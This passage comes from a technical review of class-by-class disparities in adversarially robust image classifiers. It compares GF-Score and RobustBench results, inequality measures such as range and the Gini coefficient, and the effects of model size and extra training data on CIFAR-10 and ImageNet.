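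The trend is good news for weak classes, but it doesn't show that their disadvantage has shrunk. Suppose the classes of every network have the same spread in log-odds, about 0.7, as in Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For a class accuracy near the mean $\bar a$, a small difference in log-odds corresponds to a difference in accuracy about $\bar a(1-\bar a)$ times as large, which gives

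$$S \approx 0.7\,\bar a\,(1-\bar a), \qquad R = \frac{S}{\bar a} \approx 0.7\,(1-\bar a).$$

The original PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues has 44.0% robust accuracy, and the best model in the 2021 survey has 66.6%. When the average rises from 44.0% to 66.6%, the formula gives a standard deviation that falls from 17 to 16 points and a relative standard deviation that falls from 0.39 to 0.23. The relative measure would therefore improve a lot even if the differences in log-odds stayed the same. In that case, a class 1.2 log-odds below the average would double its accuracy, from 19% to 38%.

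For attacks under the $\ell_2$ norm, average accuracy in the survey ranges from 66% to 82%. The same assumption implies that the standard deviation also falls, from about 16 to 10 points, because the strong classes have less room to improve. Croce and colleagues found that the relative standard deviation falls as robustness increases among these models, but they show the results only as a plot.

### A score based on confidence

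*GF-Score* reports the opposite trend, that more robust models have larger differences between classes. It covers 17 CIFAR-10 models trained for $\ell_2$ attacks and 5 ImageNet models trained for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it judges them by their confidence, without attacking them. If $p_c(x)$ is the network's output for class $c$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an image $x$ with correct label $y$ scores

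$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\Big\{p_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} p_c(x),\; 0\Big\}.$$

A cat picture with outputs of 0.70 for cat and 0.25 for dog scores $1.253 \times 0.45 = 0.56$. A misclassified picture scores 0, and the highest possible score is about 1.253. The score of a class, $\Omega_c$, is the average score of its images.

*GF-Score* presents $g(x)$ as a guaranteed lower bound on the $\ell_2$ distance that an attacker must move the image to change the prediction. This guarantee cannot hold for every network, because the formula uses only the outputs for the unaltered image. An undefended network that is almost certain of its correct answers would score close to the maximum, yet the standard network on RobustBench fails on every CIFAR-10 image at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. It is safer to read the score as an average confidence margin.

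Three measures then summarise the class scores. The range and the worst-class score correspond to the best-to-worst gap and worst-class accuracy. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, compares all pairs of classes:

$$\mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |\Omega_i - \Omega_j|}{2K^2\,\bar\Omega},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar\Omega$ their mean score. The coefficient is 0 when all classes score the same. If a network's scores all double, its range doubles too, but its Gini coefficient stays the same.

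Adversarially trained networks differ greatly in confidence. Croce and colleagues found that most robust models are underconfident, some severely. In the *GF-Score* results, Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Model | AutoAttack accuracy | Average score | Range | Gini | Worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 73.7% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.047 | 0.158 |
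| Augustin2020 | 72.9% | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.142 | 0.218 | 0.652 |

*GF-Score* calls Wu2020 the fairest of the 17 models and Augustin2020 the most unequal, based on the range of each model's class scores. Yet Augustin2020 has the lower Gini coefficient, and its weakest class scores higher than Wu2020's strongest. The difference in range mostly reflects how confident the two networks are. For the same reason, these scores are not evidence that Augustin2020 is more robust on cats than Wu2020 is on trucks.

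*GF-Score* offers a correction that divides the outputs by a temperature before rescaling them. The correction uses the temperature that brings the models' ranking by score closest to their ranking by clean accuracy. The average scores then differ between models by a factor of two instead of six, and their rank correlation with RobustBench accuracy rises from 0.66 to 0.87. However, the published class scores are uncorrected.

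### Why the two surveys disagree

The 17 CIFAR-10 models in *GF-Score* have the same names as the 17 $\ell_2$ models in the RobustBench survey. Two of the listed accuracies differ by about a point, so a few checkpoints may have changed, but the surveys seem to cover largely the same networks. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from the *GF-Score* tables. A value of 1 means that the models rank in the same order on both quantities, and −1 means that the order is reversed.

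| Measure | Correlation with average score | Correlation with AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gini coefficient | −0.81 | −0.67 |
| Worst-class score | 0.93 | 0.74 |

More robust models tend to have a wider range of class scores, as *GF-Score* reports, but they also tend to have a lower Gini coefficient and a higher worst-class score. On a relative measure such as the Gini coefficient, the *GF-Score* results therefore agree with RobustBench, and most of the conflict comes from the paper's use of the range.

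The correlations are weaker with AutoAttack accuracy than with the average score. Part of the link between range and score comes from confidence, which raises both. The 17 models come from only ten research groups and share many training methods, so they provide less evidence than 17 independent networks would.

### Three sizes on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues trained three of the five ImageNet models, which differ in size, against the same attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 326 image classifiers, lists the sizes of these architectures. Each best-class score below is the worst-class score plus the range.

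| Network | Parameters | AutoAttack accuracy | Average score | Range | Best class | Gini | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 25.3% | 0.280 | 1.126 | 1.126 | 0.454 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 35.0% | 0.444 | 1.198 | 1.201 | 0.350 | 0.003 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 38.1% | 0.545 | 1.231 | 1.240 | 0.299 | 0.009 |

The range grows with size only because the best class improves. In the largest network, that class has reached 99% of the maximum score, so the range can hardly grow further. Once the best class reaches the maximum, any improvement in the worst class will narrow the range.

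The Gini coefficient, which measures relative inequality across all classes, falls by a third as the networks get larger. It falls because the average score grows faster than the absolute differences between classes. The average difference between two classes picked at random rises from 0.25 in the ResNet-18 to 0.31 in the ResNet-50 and 0.33 in the WideResNet.

The worst-class score rises only from 0.000 to 0.009, which is less than 1% of the maximum and too small an improvement to matter in practice. In the two smaller networks, the worst class is n04525038. *GF-Score* labels it "viaduct", but that code means velvet in ImageNet's class list. Velvet is a material, so many of its photographs probably show an object that belongs to another class, and a larger network cannot fix that.

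The other two ImageNet models are also ResNet-50s, trained with different recipes, which helps to separate the effect of recipe from that of size. Across the three ResNet-50s, AutoAttack accuracy ranges from 26.2% to 35.0%, but the Gini coefficient ranges only from 0.350 to 0.388. Within Salman and colleagues' series, the Gini coefficient changes by 0.104 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Size made more difference to the Gini coefficient than recipe did, though the comparison covers only five networks.

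### Separating size from extra data

In most rankings of published models, size and data change together. The 14 most robust CIFAR-10 models in the 2021 $\ell_\infty$ survey were all WideResNets, and all were trained on either synthetic images or photographs from outside the dataset. Comparing such models therefore cannot establish whether size, data or some other difference made robust accuracy more equal between classes.

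The *GF-Score* tables contain a few closer comparisons. The first three rows below show networks of different sizes trained by one research group. The last three show networks with the same architecture but different extra data. The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step.

| Group and change | AutoAttack accuracy | Average score | Range | Gini | Worst class |
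|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi: PreActResNet-18 → WideResNet-28-10 → WideResNet-70-16 | 75.9 → 78.8 → 80.4% | 0.302 → 0.352 → 0.381 | 0.326 → 0.359 → 0.360 | 0.193 → 0.191 → 0.178 | 0.121 → 0.144 → 0.166 |
| Sehwag: ResNet-18 → WideResNet-34-10 | 74.4 → 77.2% | 0.186 → 0.232 | 0.248 → 0.302 | 0.258 → 0.250 | 0.054 → 0.060 |
| Augustin: ResNet-50 → WideResNet-34-10 | 72.9 → 76.3% | 0.488 → 0.483 | 0.435 → 0.385 | 0.142 → 0.135 | 0.218 → 0.242 |
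| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16: synthetic images → outside photographs | 80.4 → 82.3% | 0.381 → 0.465 | 0.360 → 0.333 | 0.178 → 0.135 | 0.166 → 0.283 |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16: no extra data → outside photographs | 74.5 → 80.5% | 0.111 → 0.480 | 0.121 → 0.348 | 0.192 → 0.138 | 0.046 → 0.288 |
| Augustin, WideResNet-34-10: standard version → version with extra data | 76.3 → 78.8% | 0.483 → 0.526 | 0.385 → 0.319 | 0.135 → 0.105 | 0.242 → 0.335 |

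In all six rows, the Gini coefficient falls and the worst-class score rises. The range rises in three rows and falls in the other three. Larger networks and extra data each seem to help the weakest class, at least by the worst-class score.

Rebuffi and colleagues' three networks provide the cleanest test of model size, since all three were trained on synthetic images. Every class had higher robust accuracy in the largest network than in the smallest. Cat and dog gained the least, 0.045 each, and truck gained the most, 0.120. Relative to accuracy in the smallest network, however, cat improved by 37% and automobile, the best class, by 18%.

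In the same family, changing the data had a larger effect than changing the model size. Replacing synthetic images with outside photographs raised the cat score of the WideResNet-70-16 by 70% and the ratio of that score to the average from 0.44 to 0.61. Moving from PreActResNet-18 to the much larger WideResNet-70-16 had raised the ratio only from 0.40 to 0.44.

Confidence complicates comparisons of training data more than comparisons of model size. With outside photographs, the average score of Gowal and colleagues' network more than quadrupled while its AutoAttack accuracy rose by only 6 points, so the photographs must have made it much more confident as well as more robust. RobustBench lists both versions of the Augustin model as using outside data, so comparing them doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of that data either. Measuring how much of these gains is real robustness would require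 an attack on each class.

Extra data can partly replace model size. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a PreActResNet-18 trained with synthetic images reaches an average robust accuracy of 56.7%, close to the 57.1% of a WideResNet-70-16 trained without extra data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used the generator BigGAN in place of the true source of images, to control how much of that source the training data covered. Larger networks gained more as coverage grew, and with full coverage a WideResNet-70-16 was 17.4 points more robust than a ResNet-18.

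Synthetic images may not help all classes equally. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) describes a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 that reproduced some classes more faithfully than others, which affected how much each class gained from the synthetic images. The classifiers in that study had standard rather than adversarial training, and the results for individual classes were noisy. Still, if a generator produces poor images of cats, adding millions of its images to adversarial training could widen the gap between classes while raising average robust accuracy.

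### Newer architectures on ImageNet

Salman and colleagues' networks date from 2020, and later models are more robust for their size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compares several models under AutoAttack on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. Salman and colleagues' WideResNet-50-2 scores 40.0%. A small ConvNeXt, a more modern convolutional network, scores 50.1% with less than half as many parameters as the WideResNet, and a small vision transformer scores 49.5% with a third as many as the WideResNet. Larger models still score higher within one family. Three versions of XCiT, another transformer, score 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6% as their parameters increase from 26 to 104 million.

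Hesse and colleagues measured how evenly adversarially trained models treat the ImageNet classes, but only on clean images. To calculate "class balance", they take the standard deviations of accuracy and average confidence across classes, subtract each from 1, and take the geometric mean of the two results. A higher value means the model treats the classes more equally.

| Adversarially trained model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Class balance |
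|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Salman) | 26 million | 64% | 0.74 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman) | 69 million | 68% | 0.74 |
| ConvNeXt-T (Singh) | 29 million | 73% | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-S (Singh) | 50 million | 74% | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-B (Singh) | 89 million | 76% | 0.78 |
| ConvNeXt-L (Singh) | 198 million | 77% | 0.79 |
| Swin-B (Liu) | 88 million | 77% | 0.79 |
| Swin-L (Liu) | 196 million | 79% | 0.79 |

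Within each family, model size makes almost no difference to the balance between classes. The largest ConvNeXt is nearly seven times the size of the smallest and scores 0.01 higher, which is about the precision of the table. The difference between the 2020 networks and the newer ones is larger, at 0.04 to 0.05, and the smallest ConvNeXt is more balanced than a WideResNet more than twice its size. The newer models differ in both architecture and training recipe, so either could be responsible.

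Accuracy may also explain much of this. Hesse and colleagues found a strong correlation between accuracy and class balance across all 326 models, most of which had standard training. Clean accuracy in the table is already well above 50%, so the strong classes have less room to pull ahead as it rises further. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is lower, so a model's differences between classes could shrink on clean images but stay the same or grow under attack.

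### Missing results for recent models

A non-exhaustive literature search found no class-by-class table of attack results for WideResNet-70-16 or larger networks, for vision transformers, or for networks trained on tens of millions of diffusion-generated images. The 2021 RobustBench survey includes several WideResNet-70-16 models but shows class accuracies only as curves.

Even research on fairness between classes tends to leave out per-class results for large models. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) uses a WideResNet-70-16 to teach a smaller network on CIFAR-100, but reports only average accuracies for the teacher, such as 30.0% under AutoAttack. For diffusion-generated data, the closest result is from Jin and colleagues, whose WideResNet-28-10 had 0% robust accuracy on its worst Tiny-ImageNet class.

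Current training recipes would allow a better test of whether more generated data helps cats as much as cars. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes TRADES training on CIFAR-10 with 1, 20 and 50 million synthetic images from the same source, and the test would compare class accuracies across those networks. Measuring the missing class accuracies for older models requires no new training, since RobustBench offers the networks for download and its shortened attack can cover all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.
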